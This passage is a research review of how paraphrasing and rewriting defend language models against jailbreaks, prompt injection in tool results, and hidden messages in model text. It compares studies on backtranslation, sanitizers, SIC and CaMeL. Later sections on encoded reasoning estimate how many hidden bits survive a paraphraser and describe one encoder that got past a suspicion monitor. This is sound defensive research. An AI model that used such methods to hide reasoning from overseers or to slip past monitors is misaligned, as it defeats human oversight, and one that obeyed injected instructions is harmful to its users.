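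Ji and colleagues also found that adversarial suffixes can have meaning to a model. When they had Vicuna paraphrase 100 prompts with GCG suffixes, 17 of the paraphrases dropped the suffix and the other 83 turned it into a readable instruction, such as to answer in a cheerful tone, in a particular format or as computer code. When people saw two such paraphrases and one of the model's answers to an original attack, they matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

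A suffix can carry some meaning, and a faithful paraphraser may pass that meaning on. But paraphrasing still cut GCG's success rate from 100% to 12% or 20%, so most of the attack's effect seems to have depended on the exact tokens. The choice of paraphraser may also matter, because Jain and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5 ignored the suffix in most cases.

### Guessing the prompt from the answer

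An attacker writes the prompt, so any defense that rewrites the prompt has to start from text the attacker controls. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, start from the model's answer instead. Backtranslation has three steps:

1. The target model answers the prompt. If it refuses, the user gets a standard refusal.
2. A second model reads only the answer and guesses what the user asked for. If several requests would fit, it picks the most harmful.
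3. The target model answers the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets the standard refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the first answer, unchanged.

Suppose a stranger uses a suffix to get the suppliers' bank details out of the school's agent. The second model receives the list of bank details and infers that somebody asked for them. The agent then receives that request in plain words, without the suffix, and can refuse it.

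This method takes two extra model calls. The second model can be inexpensive to run, and the final answer can stop once it is clear whether the target is refusing. On harmless prompts, the average time rose from 42 seconds to 87, or to 50 when the final answer stopped after 20 tokens. Paraphrasing took 45 seconds and SmoothLLM took 128.

In tests on Vicuna-13B, GCG attacks succeeded 92% of the time without a defense, 16% with paraphrasing, 8% with SmoothLLM and 2% with backtranslation. Backtranslation's advantage was much larger against AutoDAN's readable prompts, which succeeded 96% of the time without a defense, 70% with paraphrasing, 76% with SmoothLLM and 4% with backtranslation. A readable attack may survive paraphrasing because its story is part of its meaning. Backtranslation usually removes the story because a second model guesses the request from the first model's response, without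 seeing the original prompt.

A wrong guess can make the target refuse a harmless prompt. For models whose token probabilities are available, Wang and colleagues therefore ignore a guess if the first answer would be an unlikely response to it. Backtranslation lowered Vicuna's average rating on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions scored from 1 to 10, from 6.80 to 6.34 with this check and to 6.11 without it. Backtranslation also needs a target that refuses plain harmful requests, and it may fail if the answer is in a cipher that the second model can't read.

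Paraphrasing did well on the same quality test, scoring 6.69 to SmoothLLM's 5.89. This looks like a much smaller loss of quality than the one Jain and colleagues found. The kind of prompt probably explains some of the difference. Ji and colleagues also used InstructionFollow, a benchmark that checks exact requirements, such as writing only in lower case. With paraphrasing, Vicuna's score fell from 46.8% to 29.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 60.8% to 40.7%. A paraphrase that is close enough for a general question can still obscure an exact requirement.

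### Where paraphrasing stands in newer comparisons

*SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu et al., 2026) compared 16 defenses on newer models. Paraphrasing was originally meant to stop GCG attacks, but Llama-3.1-8B resisted all of them without any defense, so they could not be used to test whether paraphrasing worked on that model. The other eight attacks still succeeded at least some of the time, and the average success rate across all nine was 34%.

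Paraphrasing reduced that average to 0.67%. Only one defense did better, and it did so by refusing every prompt, including the harmless ones. The table compares paraphrasing with three other defenses. Self-Reminder adds a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests, and SafeProbing had one of the best balances between protection and drawbacks. The last three columns come from XSTest, which mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that can look harmful. The quality score averages ratings for relevance, quality and helpfulness.

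| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | Average attack success | Harmless prompts refused | Quality score | Response time (no defense = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 8.0% | 76.0% | 1 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.67% | 33.2% | 47.0% | 3.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 20.0% | 10.0% | 66.6% | 4.3 |
| Self-Reminder | 6.4% | 22.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| SafeProbing | 5.1% | 6.4% | 74.6% | 1.1 |

By these numbers, paraphrasing gives excellent protection, but few developers would accept its side effects. It made the model refuse a third of the harmless prompts and answer the rest much less well. It also raised the success rate of plain harmful requests, with no attack added, from 2.5% to 6.5%. The pattern was similar on a second model, Qwen3.5-4B, where the success rate of plain harmful requests rose from 3.7% to 10.4%. Paraphrasing therefore made the models not only more cautious but also worse at distinguishing harmful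 requests from harmless ones.

Most of the attacks that paraphrasing stopped in this test were readable or used a code, and in theory a faithful paraphrase should have preserved much of their content. The low quality scores suggest that the paraphrases weren't very faithful. A paraphraser that loses details will break attacks that depend on them, such as a request hidden in a cipher, but it will also break harmless prompts that need their details.

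Similar methods gave almost no protection in a test of fluent prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 attacks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The attacks included role-play and invented scenarios. Their average success rate was 13.3% without a defense, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing over seven rewrites.

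The averages combine very different results across models. Four of the six refused every prompt without any defense, so adding one could only match or worsen that result. The two weaker models, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1, accounted for nearly all the successful attacks. Semantic smoothing raised the attack success rate from 24% to 32% on Phi-4 and from 56% to 62.5% on Granite. Pratap and colleagues argue that the attack in such prompts lies in their meaning, so it survives any rewrite that preserves that meaning. They add that rewriting may sometimes produce wording the model has not learned to refuse.

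SmoothLLM raised the rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%, the largest increase in these tests. If the defense had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance of a difference this large. But the researchers tested 30 combinations of model and defense without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one or two results like this could easily arise by chance. The tests provide stronger evidence that the defenses failed to help than that they did harm.

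In a much smaller test, reported in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) found that the effect of paraphrasing can depend on the target model. Each model paraphrased its own prompts. With 20 role-play and disguised prompts per model, attack success fell from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise amounts to two prompts, so it could be chance. The difference between the two models is larger, although the program that judged the answers had known faults. A standing reminder to refuse harmful requests worked as well as paraphrasing on Llama, cut the rate on Mistral to 10%, and needed no second model call.

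SmoothLLM has performed worst outside its original setting. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* (2025), it had the highest average attack success rate of the defenses compared, 30.3%, compared with 13.5% for the best defense. It also refused relatively many harmless prompts. The survey suggests that changing characters in the prompt works mainly against adversarial suffixes.

These results give little reason to paraphrase every prompt to a model that already refuses most harmful requests. In the broadest comparison, Self-Reminder and SafeProbing came fairly close to paraphrasing's protection and kept nearly all the quality. Paraphrasing makes more sense as a second step for prompts that a detector has flagged, as Jain and colleagues proposed in 2023. However, the 2026 tests used models with at most 35 billion weights, and a more capable paraphraser might preserve harmless prompts better.

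### What a fixed set of attacks can show

Most of these figures come from attacks that researchers prepared in advance and replayed against each defense. Replaying attacks is a fair imitation of someone who copies a prompt from the internet, and it lets researchers compare defenses on identical prompts. It can also prove that a defense fails. If ordinary prompts from Reddit get through, researchers don't need to test the defense against a more skilled attacker.

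The success rates are harder to compare between studies because the judges differ. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest rating for harmfulness. Robey and colleagues noticed that some judges counted confused replies, in which the model complained that the question made no sense, as successful attacks. Niloy and Rahaman used a program that looked for set phrases of refusal but missed those with curly apostrophes. At least 80 of the 472 successes it recorded across their whole study were refusals.

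The choice of attacks can also make a defense look better than it is. The prompts that Ji and colleagues replayed on Vicuna had all succeeded against the undefended model. Some may have succeeded only because of a lucky choice of words, so almost any change would make them fail. A drop from 100% therefore partly measures how closely the attacks had been fitted to the undefended model. Pratap and colleagues used prompts that nobody had tuned to their six models, which may be one reason rewriting had so little effect.

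A fixed set also covers only some of the ways to run an attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined PAIR and another type of attack under many settings. For both, other settings succeeded on some requests where the most successful single setting had failed. A developer who fixes only the cases in a published benchmark may leave those requests exposed.

The largest gap appears when the attacker can test prompts on the defended system. Wang and colleagues ran PAIR against the undefended model and added the defense afterwards, then ran it against the model with its defense already in place. In the second case, PAIR could revise its prompts based on the defended model's responses.

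| Defense on Vicuna-13B | PAIR success, prompts written for the bare model | PAIR success, prompts written for the defended model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 96% |
| SmoothLLM | 24% | 98% |
| Backtranslation | 6% | 44% |

Paraphrasing and SmoothLLM no longer gave any protection. Ji and colleagues found much the same for paraphrasing on Vicuna, where PAIR succeeded 70% of the time against the defended model and 76% without a defense. Vicuna has weak safety training, and the loss of protection was smaller on models with more of it. Wang and colleagues found that PAIR's success against paraphrasing on GPT-3.5 rose from 22% to 36% when it could refine its prompts against the defended model, still well below the 64% without a defense. This required only the defended model's replies, not the paraphraser's weights or instruction.

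## Tests in which the attacker knows that the input is rewritten

A test on a fixed set of attacks gives an average over prompts that somebody else chose, but an attacker who can practice on the defended system, as PAIR did on Vicuna, needs only one prompt that works. Suppose a rewriter stops 99 of 100 old prompts. The attack success rate on that set is 1%, yet an attacker who can try all 100 on the real system will find the one that works and can then use it repeatedly. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind met this problem when it tested defenses for its Gemini models: small changes to an attack got past many defenses that had done well on a fixed set.

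### What a fair adaptive test fixes in advance

Testers should decide beforehand what the attacker knows, which parts of the system they can observe, and how many attempts they get. Otherwise the testers can stop looking for attacks as soon as the result suits them.

*Soft Instruction De-escalation Defense* (Walter, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows which model the agent uses, how outside text reaches it and what defenses are in place. This follows the rule in cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows roughly what users ask for but not the private data the attack is meant to steal, so they develop each attack on invented data and measure its success on new cases.

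The attacker's level of access matters more with a rewriter than with most defenses. An attacker who can read the rewritten text learns which words the rewriter kept, while one who sees only the agent's final behavior has to guess. An attacker with the rewriter's weights can automate the search for inputs that still work after rewriting, as Jain and colleagues did in their white-box test.

The budget can decide the result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds, with more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, with only their default safeguards, gave up all their planted secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also leaked all of them, which a ten-round test would have missed. (When a developer trains a model against a paraphraser,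 the training steps are the budget.)

A fair test also has to measure whether the defense makes the model less useful. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, call for testing defenses against both existing and adaptive attacks, on a variety of tasks, and checking that the model is still generally useful. Existing defenses did worse under those conditions than their designers had reported. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) adds that designers should name the types of attack a defense covers instead of claiming protection against all of them.

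### Instructions inside web pages, emails and tool results

Many of these tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into material that a model is supposed to treat as data. For example, the school's agent might open a supplier's web page to check a price and find an instruction to send the school's bank details somewhere. The attacker is a third party who never talks to the agent directly.

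Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, define prompt injection using two tasks, the user's and the attacker's. The user's task consists of an instruction s and data x, and the model f should return f(s ⊕ x), where ⊕ joins two texts. The attacker can't change s but replaces x with an altered version so that the model carries out the attacker's task instead.

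An injected instruction may be ordinary, such as one to forward an email. Shi and colleagues point out that even a model that never produces harmful content could follow it. Rewriting can disrupt an adversarial suffix so that the model refuses the harmful request, but the model would not refuse an ordinary instruction anyway. The rewriter therefore has to remove the instruction or keep the model from treating it as one.

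Liu and colleagues tried plain paraphrasing, in which GPT-4 paraphrased the data and then used the result to do the user's task. They expected this to disrupt the order of the injected text, which typically began by pretending that the user's task was finished. Across seven kinds of task, the average score on the attacker's task fell from 0.75 to 0.21, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was at least 0.38 with each of the four other preventive defenses they tested.

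When there was no attack, paraphrasing also lowered the average score on the user's task the most, by 0.14. Nearly half of that loss came from grammar correction, which fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphraser had already replaced the sentences that needed correcting. Detection of hateful posts fell from 0.79 to 0.50, but detection of spam only from 0.92 to 0.90. The loss therefore depends on whether the task requires the original wording. None of the attacks took the paraphraser into account, so the 0.21 probably overstates how well paraphrasing works as a defense.

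Paraphrasing can increase the number of completed tasks rather than reduce it. *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) tested injections disguised to fit the subject of a document. With a paraphraser in place, a Llama model failed 23 tasks instead of 45. Most of the original failures were refusals, which paraphrasing eliminated, possibly by removing whatever had triggered them.

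Some systems paraphrase the user's search query instead of the retrieved text. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports that this gave little protection, and that attacks were no less successful when the attacker expected it.

### Rewriters that strip out instructions

In later designs, the rewriter is told to remove instructions. Even the paraphraser in the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) is prompted to delete commands and anything that resembles them.

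In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) placed such a rewriter, which they call a sanitizer, between an agent and its tools. The sanitizer receives the user's request and the tool's output, and rewrites the output to remove anything that would make the agent do something unrelated to the request. They tested it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. With GPT-4o as the agent, the sanitizer cut the attack success rate from 58% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 74% of tasks with the sanitizer and 83% without it.

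Bhagwatkar and colleagues distrusted these benchmarks, even though their method had done well on them. Some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrote information the agent needed, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent failed whether or not it obeyed the attacker. On a corrected version, the sanitizer still stopped nearly every attack, but it seemed to reduce the agent's performance more than before. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 82% to 67%.

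Bhagwatkar and colleagues then attacked the messaging tasks in three stages, moving to the next stage only where the previous one had failed. Stock attacks always failed against the sanitizer. Templates that disguised the injection as harmless information succeeded in 12.5% of cases, and a model that knew the defense and revised its attacks over ten rounds succeeded in another 17.5%, for a total of 30%. The total for PromptArmor, which looks for injections and removes them, was 75.5%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues think their sanitizer did better because it rewrites the whole output and so depends less on recognizing particular phrases. Ten rounds is not many, though, and an attacker with more rounds might have narrowed the gap.

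Walter and colleagues built SIC (soft instruction control), a rewriter that also checks whether it is working. It first adds a harmless instruction about cleaning windows to the incoming text. A model then replaces every instruction it finds with a placeholder. If the instruction about windows is still there afterwards, something has interfered with the rewriting, and the agent stops. The agent also stops if a further check finds any remaining instructions. Otherwise, it gets the text without the placeholders.

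They compared SIC with four other defenses, first on two standard attacks and then on an adaptive attack in which a language model repeatedly varied the most promising attempts. One of the four, MELON, reruns the agent without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same actions. The other three are classifiers that flag suspicious text.

| Defense | Success of the better stock attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries per successful adaptive attack |
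|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI's detector | 6.3% | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26.0% | 75% | 45 |
| MELON | 0.4% | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 3.7% | 49% | 82 |
| SIC | 0% | 15% | 126 |

The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time against an undefended agent, after a median of 58 queries. The two tests used different selections of tasks, so the columns are only roughly comparable, but this difference is unlikely to explain MELON's jump from 0.4% to 71%. Under the stock attacks alone, MELON and SIC appeared almost equally secure.

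SIC's protection made the agent much less useful. With GPT-4o and no attack, the agent completed 56% of tasks with SIC and 79% with PromptGuard. Walter and colleagues describe SIC's loss of performance as minor, which is hard to reconcile with that difference.

They also tried deleting instructions, or rephrasing them as statements, instead of replacing them with placeholders. All three versions stopped the stock attack used for this comparison, but the agent completed the fewest tasks under attack when the rewriter rephrased instructions. Some rephrased instructions still set off the final check, and others obscured what the agent was supposed to do. For example, some models failed when "Please pay the amount" became a statement that payment was possible.

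### Removing instructions that the task needs

Agents often have to follow instructions they find while working on a task. A programmer who asks an agent to repair a database may expect it to read the setup notes and do what they say. Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, built 89 computer tasks around this problem. They moved a necessary piece of information from the user's request to a file or other output the agent would probably come across, and put an irrelevant instruction next to it, such as one to save the system's version number.

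With GPT-5.4 mini as the agent, SIC reduced the share of runs in which the agent carried out the irrelevant instruction from 65% to 3%. It also reduced the share of completed tasks from 36% to 1%, because it removed the necessary information too. The other rewriting and filtering methods mostly had the same problem. Task Shield, which uses the agent's own model to check whether an instruction serves the user's goal, kept completion at 33% while cutting the irrelevant actions to 7%, but it did much worse with two other models.

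Without a defense, Claude Opus 4.7 ignored 94% of the irrelevant instructions and still solved most of the tasks when it had seen the missing information. GPT-5.5, which was about as good at the original tasks, ignored only 27%. A capable agent can sometimes distinguish irrelevant instructions from information it needs better than a filter in front of it can. However, the irrelevant instructions were harmless, and nobody had adapted them to get past the model.

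An attack success rate doesn't measure this kind of loss. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measures it by planting sentences that contain information the task needs. In one task, the model has to list every university in a document, and the planted sentence is a question about which state Stanford is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that suppresses it does neither. The last two both count as secure, but only the model that lists Stanford has done the task properly.

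Hermon and colleagues tested 48 models and model-level defenses, and none scored high on both security and fidelity to the data. They did not test separate rewriters, which may do better or worse. The trade-off may not be permanent, since further training on such examples raised one model's fidelity in editing tasks from 46.5% to 83.2% while security stayed above 99%.

### Harmful meaning and a misled rewriter

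The attacks that got past SIC mostly contained no instructions. They presented the attacker's goal as a description of the current situation, and the agent acted on it. SIC looks for instructions, so it left these passages unchanged. A stricter rewriter could remove some of them but would also remove more of the content users need.

Harmful content can also be part of the text's meaning. If a supplier's page gives a false price, a faithful rewrite will keep that price. Walter and colleagues expect attacks made of false data alone to get past SIC. Stopping them requires a second source that the attacker doesn't control, such as an earlier invoice.

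The rewriter can also fail because it reads the attacker's text. It is usually a language model that has the same difficulty separating data from instructions as the agent it protects. *CommandSans* (2025) concludes that prompting another model to clean the text is therefore not enough. A more capable rewriter might be easier to mislead. Among the ten models that Liu and colleagues attacked, larger ones tended to follow injected instructions more often (a correlation of 0.63). Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions well are sometimes easier to attack.

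SIC's planted sentence guards against part of this problem by showing when the rewriter has stopped removing instructions altogether, but it can't reveal a mistake on a single passage.

### Forcing the output into a fixed format

A developer can limit the damage from a misled rewriter by restricting what it may write. Suppose the school's rewriter reads supplier pages and fills in a form with three fields: one of three approved suppliers, a price in whole pounds from 0 to 500, and a weekday for delivery. An ordinary program rejects anything else. The form has 3 × 501 × 5 = 7,515 possible contents, so it can carry at most log₂ 7,515, or about 13 bits, which is less than two characters of ordinary text. An instruction to send bank details would not fit. Even an attacker in full control of the rewriter could only choose a wrong supplier, price or day.

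Without a form to limit its output, a misled rewriter can write anything the agent can read. But free rewriting can also pass on information that nobody anticipated. The form has no field for a note that the supplier has recalled its paper, for example, and adding a field for general remarks would allow free text again.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) combines two components. The main one has a model extract only the data the agent needs, in a required format and subject to checks that the values make sense. When the agent needs a long passage, the second component finds and removes injected instructions. Attacks succeeded less often against the two together than against any other defense compared. Letting the model reason for longer improved extraction but made the second component less accurate, so better models may help extraction more than removal.

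CommandSans uses a small classifier to mark the words that are instructions to an AI system, and a program deletes them. The classifier can't write new text and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so an attacker has far fewer ways to exploit it. False statements still pass through because they aren't instructions.

CaMeL restricts the agent as well as the text. One part plans the work from the user's request alone, another handles outside data, and fixed policies limit how data can move between them. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list its attack success rate on AgentDojo as zero, the same as their sanitizer's, but it completed only 54% of tasks when there was no attack. It also took two and a half times as long as their method on two groups of tasks. Mavali and colleagues consider it infeasible to write such policies in advance for long computer tasks where each step depends on what the agent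 has just found.

### Whether raising the attacker's cost is enough

Walter and colleagues argue that SIC is useful even though it can fail. An attack has to survive the rewriting, avoid the checks and still influence the agent, and changes that help with one of these can hurt another. Against SIC, their adaptive attacker needed about twice as many queries for a successful attack as it did without a defense, and far fewer attacks succeeded. That attacker also knew the whole system and tailored every attack to a single case, which few real attackers could do. Shi and colleagues similarly defend imperfect measures, because formal guarantees currently exist only for small models in artificial settings.

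The argument is strongest where attempts are slow or risky. A fraudster who has to send real invoices to a real school might attract attention long before the hundredth attempt. The argument is much weaker if the attacker can buy or copy the same agent and practice in private, because 126 queries are then easy to make. Having many targets also helps the attacker. If an attack has a 15% chance of success against each of ten agents, and the results are independent, it succeeds against at least one about 80% of the time.

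A rewriter therefore makes more sense as one of several defenses than as the only protection for a system that reads web pages and has access to a bank account. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. An attacker's prompt can't change the rule such code applies, but the code works only where the developer can state exactly what must not get out.

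## Experiments that plant a hidden message and paraphrase it

Researchers plant hidden messages to test paraphrasing because messages hidden in a model's own text are much harder to find than prompt injection attacks, which people have already written. They hide a known message in a text, paraphrase the text, and check how much of the message a receiver can still recover. Roger and Greenblatt established this method in 2023.

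### A model that consults its own opening sentence

Roger and Greenblatt trained a GPT-3.5-Turbo model to match its users' politics, which it had to infer from their biographies. Each biography gave the user's year of birth and said that the user liked or disliked the president elected when they were a certain age. For example, a user born in 1950 who disliked the president elected when they were 22 disliked Richard Nixon, a Republican, so the model should give liberal opinions. The model could not reliably add the age to the birth year, recall who won that election and choose an opinion in one step.

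Roger and Greenblatt therefore assigned a harmless-looking opening sentence to each of the 18 presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. They trained the model on 2,000 examples in which the opening sentence matched the election and the opinion matched the user. The trained model could work out the election year, write the sentence that stood for it, and use that sentence to choose an opinion, which raised its agreement with users from 54% to 80%.

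An opening sentence might also help by giving the model more tokens to compute with before it answers. To check this, Roger and Greenblatt trained another version to start with one of the 18 sentences at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly, so the improvement came from the code. However, in two of the six training runs, the model never learned to use the code accurately, and the 80% figure is an average over all six.

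The demonstration shows that a model can use a hidden intermediate result when someone supplies the code and thousands of examples, but not whether a model would invent such a code by itself. Very little information can be enough. A choice among 18 sentences can carry log₂ 18, or about 4.2 bits, but the opinion depended on only one bit, liberal or conservative.

### Encoding, paraphrasing, decoding and scoring

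Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing separately, with codes more elaborate than they expected a model of the time to use unaided. Each test had four steps:

1. An encoder answers a question and hides a random string of n bits in the answer.
2. A paraphraser rewrites the answer.
3. A decoder that knows the code reads the rewritten answer and tries to recover the string.
4. GPT-4 compares the answer with a reference answer, both before and after paraphrasing, to measure how much quality the rewrite cost.

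The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models any number of times. The argument is that a paraphraser that can defeat the best codes people can build this way should also defeat any code a model could devise alone. Two of the six codes came from watermarking. The other four relied on instructions to a model, such as to open with a particular phrase or to devise its own way of hiding the message. The encoder also had to keep its answers good, because training would select against a model whose hidden messages made its answers worse.

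The questions came from AlpacaEval, which covers general requests, and from AQUA-RAT, a set of math problems. For the math problems, the judge rated only how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was right.

GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the text under one of two prompts. The plain prompt was an instruction to repeat the text in a different format and phrasing while keeping all the information. The context-aware prompt included the question and an instruction to keep only the information relevant to answering it, which makes the output more like a summary. For example, if an answer about exercise opens with an irrelevant number, the paraphraser should keep the number under the plain prompt but drop it under the context-aware one.

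Roger and Greenblatt excluded codes that exploited the quirks of their particular paraphraser. They reasoned that a developer would train the paraphraser after the suspect model was finished and could remove such weaknesses then. But they did not train a paraphraser themselves, so their results show how an untrained one performs against encoders that did little to evade it, which is a weaker test than an adaptive attack.

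### Turning decoded messages into bits

Roger and Greenblatt converted f, the fraction of strings recovered in full, into bits with the capacity formula given earlier:

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

The encoder put in n bits. The two subtracted terms measure the uncertainty left after the decoder has guessed. The guess is correct with probability f. Otherwise, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 strings as equally likely to be the true one.

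One of the codes used a number from 0 to 63, so n = 6. If the decoder recovers the number half the time, the subtracted terms are 0.5 and 3.49, and the capacity is about 2 bits. The capacity is this low because the decoder's output doesn't show which half of its answers are correct. If the decoder guesses at random, it is right 1/64 of the time, the subtracted terms add up to 6, and the capacity is 0.

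Very different leaks can have the same capacity. A decoder that recovers a 30-bit string only 8% of the time also gets about 2 bits per answer on average. About one answer in twelve delivers the whole string, which is long enough to encode a random six-character password, and the rest deliver nothing. If the receiver can test the password, this is worse than a steady 2 bits per answer.

### What got through

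Without a paraphraser, some codes hid several bits in each answer with no noticeable loss of quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced this to less than 2 bits per answer. Only the two codes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through. Roger and Greenblatt convert the 2-bit limit to 3 bits per kilobyte, which fits the shorter answers in their tests, of around 750 bytes. GPT-3.5's answers to the general requests averaged 1,310 bytes, so for those the limit would be about 1.5 bits per kilobyte.

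The context-aware prompt removed more hidden information than the plain one. In a companion post, also from 2023, Roger and Greenblatt report that on the math problems, this prompt left a non-negligible amount of information in only two of the six codes. In one, the model devised its own place to hide the information. The other used made-up names and acronyms, which a cautious paraphraser copies.

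To catch such answers, they added a separate check in which GPT-3.5-Turbo rated how suspicious each answer looked. It caught the blatant versions of the acronym code, but a version designed with the check in mind still got an average of 2 bits past the context-aware paraphraser, with only a small loss of quality. This was the only case in which the encoder adapted to part of the defense, and it recovered much of what it had lost.

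Paraphrasing reduced the quality score by 8% on AlpacaEval, even when the answers contained no hidden message. On the math problems, the loss was very small compared with the difference in quality between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. To test whether the paraphraser was ignoring GPT-4's text and solving the problems itself, Roger and Greenblatt had GPT-3.5 write reasoning from scratch, with and without GPT-4's final answer as a hint. The context-aware paraphrases did better than both and kept nearly all of GPT-4's advantage, so the paraphraser was passing on useful reasoning that it could not have produced alone.

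However, a judge who rates how an argument looks can miss a changed fact. In one of the paper's examples, a model has to find the probability of drawing a king and then a heart, which is 1/52. The model multiplies 1/52 by 1/4 and gets 1/20. The paraphrase gives the product as 1/208, which is correct multiplication but still the wrong answer to the question. Someone reading the paraphrase to learn what the model concluded would get a number the model never wrote.

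At October 2023 prices, having GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase everything GPT-4 wrote added about 5% to the cost. It also added about 50% to the waiting time, because GPT-3.5-Turbo was only twice as fast as GPT-4.

### What 3 bits per kilobyte permits over a long text

Three bits can only pick one of eight options, but reasoning models write far more than a kilobyte, and the number of hidden bits grows with the length of the text. The table assumes that the rate stays at 3 bits per kilobyte, that a token is about four characters long, and that the hidden message uses 8 bits per character.

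| Text | Hidden bits | Equivalent in plain characters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kB, a short answer | 3 | less than one |
| 20 kB, about 5,000 tokens of reasoning | 60 | 7 |
| 400 kB, about 100,000 tokens of reasoning | 1,200 | 150 |
| 1 GB, the combined output of many agents | 3 million | 375,000, a short novel |

These estimates are generous, because the sender can only use the full rate if it spreads its message over many pieces of text with error correction and the receiver sees all the pieces. In their companion post, Roger and Greenblatt use this second requirement as a further defense. If the rate is 2 bits per kilobyte and no model can read more than 100 kB at once, then no model can see more than 200 hidden bits at once, which is too few to explain a complicated software flaw, for example.

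They also suggest that a developer could decide how many bits are acceptable by training models to do the dangerous task as well as they can while communicating openly, but with a strict limit on the number of bits. Suppose the models exchange a million bits in three days and make no progress, and the paraphraser would take a year to let that many through. The developer then has some reason to think that a year of leaks would be harmless. This works for tasks that need a lot of communication, but not for a signal such as "go ahead now", which needs only one bit.

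For hidden reasoning, the limit on how much a model can hide in each piece of text matters more than the total. A five-digit intermediate result takes about 16.6 bits. At 3 bits per kilobyte, a model would have to spread that result over about 5.5 kB of text before using it in the next step, which would make a long hidden calculation very slow.

But this applies only to results that have to pass through the paraphraser. The model with the 18 opening sentences wrote its sentence and its opinion in a single stretch, so paraphrasing the finished answer would have removed the hidden step but kept the plainly stated opinion it produced. Roger and Greenblatt suggest cutting long reasoning into pieces and paraphrasing each piece before the model continues. They doubt that anyone could paraphrase just a few tokens at a time, so the model could still hide some steps within each piece.

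### Six signals in loan summaries

Anwar and colleagues planted much shorter messages, of one bit each, and the paraphrasers did much worse. They used invented loan applications from English and Welsh applicants. One trained model summarized each application and then, in a separate run, decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary.

In their data, the right decision was always to accept the English applicants and reject the Welsh ones. Deciding by the applicants' finances alone would have been right only about 70% of the time. A reader that got nearly every decision right must therefore have learned the applicant's nationality from the summary, although the summaries did not mention it.

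For each of six signals, the researchers instructed a model to write about 2,500 summaries that included the signal, and filtered out those that lacked it or gave the nationality away. They then trained the model on the remaining summaries without the instruction, so that it would learn to include the signal from the examples alone. Before any paraphrasing, the trained reader was right 100% of the time with all six signals.

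An untrained copy of the same model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the paraphrasing. The mild prompt, adapted from one Roger wrote for mathematical reasoning, asked for standardized wording but told the model to keep the structure, the order and every detail. The aggressive prompt warned that the text might contain a hidden message and told the model to choose its own words, sentence breaks and layout while preserving every fact. Between 27% and 54% of the word pairs in the mild paraphrases were new, compared with 68% to 84% in the aggressive ones.

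The table shows how often the reader made the right decision after paraphrasing, for 1,000 new summaries per signal.

| What differed between English and Welsh applicants | Type of signal | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital or small letters in headings | Structural | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | Structural | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | Syntactic | 84% | 38% |
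| Active or passive voice | Syntactic | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or skeptical memo | Semantic | 100% | 95% |
| Education and work as strengths or as worries | Semantic | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one signal, the choice between active and passive voice. Its failure on the headings is unsurprising, because its prompt told it to keep the structure. Its failure on the lists is harder to explain, because the prompt forbade bullet points and asked for consistent numbering. That should have made all the lists look alike, yet the reader was still right 96% of the time. Telling a language model to standardize a text evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. A few lines of code could have put every heading in lowercase and every list in the same format without changing any facts.

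The aggressive paraphraser was far better at removing the four surface signals, although the reader still identified the list-format signal with 74% accuracy. The reader's 38% accuracy on "employment" and "job" is below the 50% expected from chance, so a little of that signal may have survived with its meaning reversed. If the reader's errors were equally likely in both directions, only about 0.04 bits would have survived.

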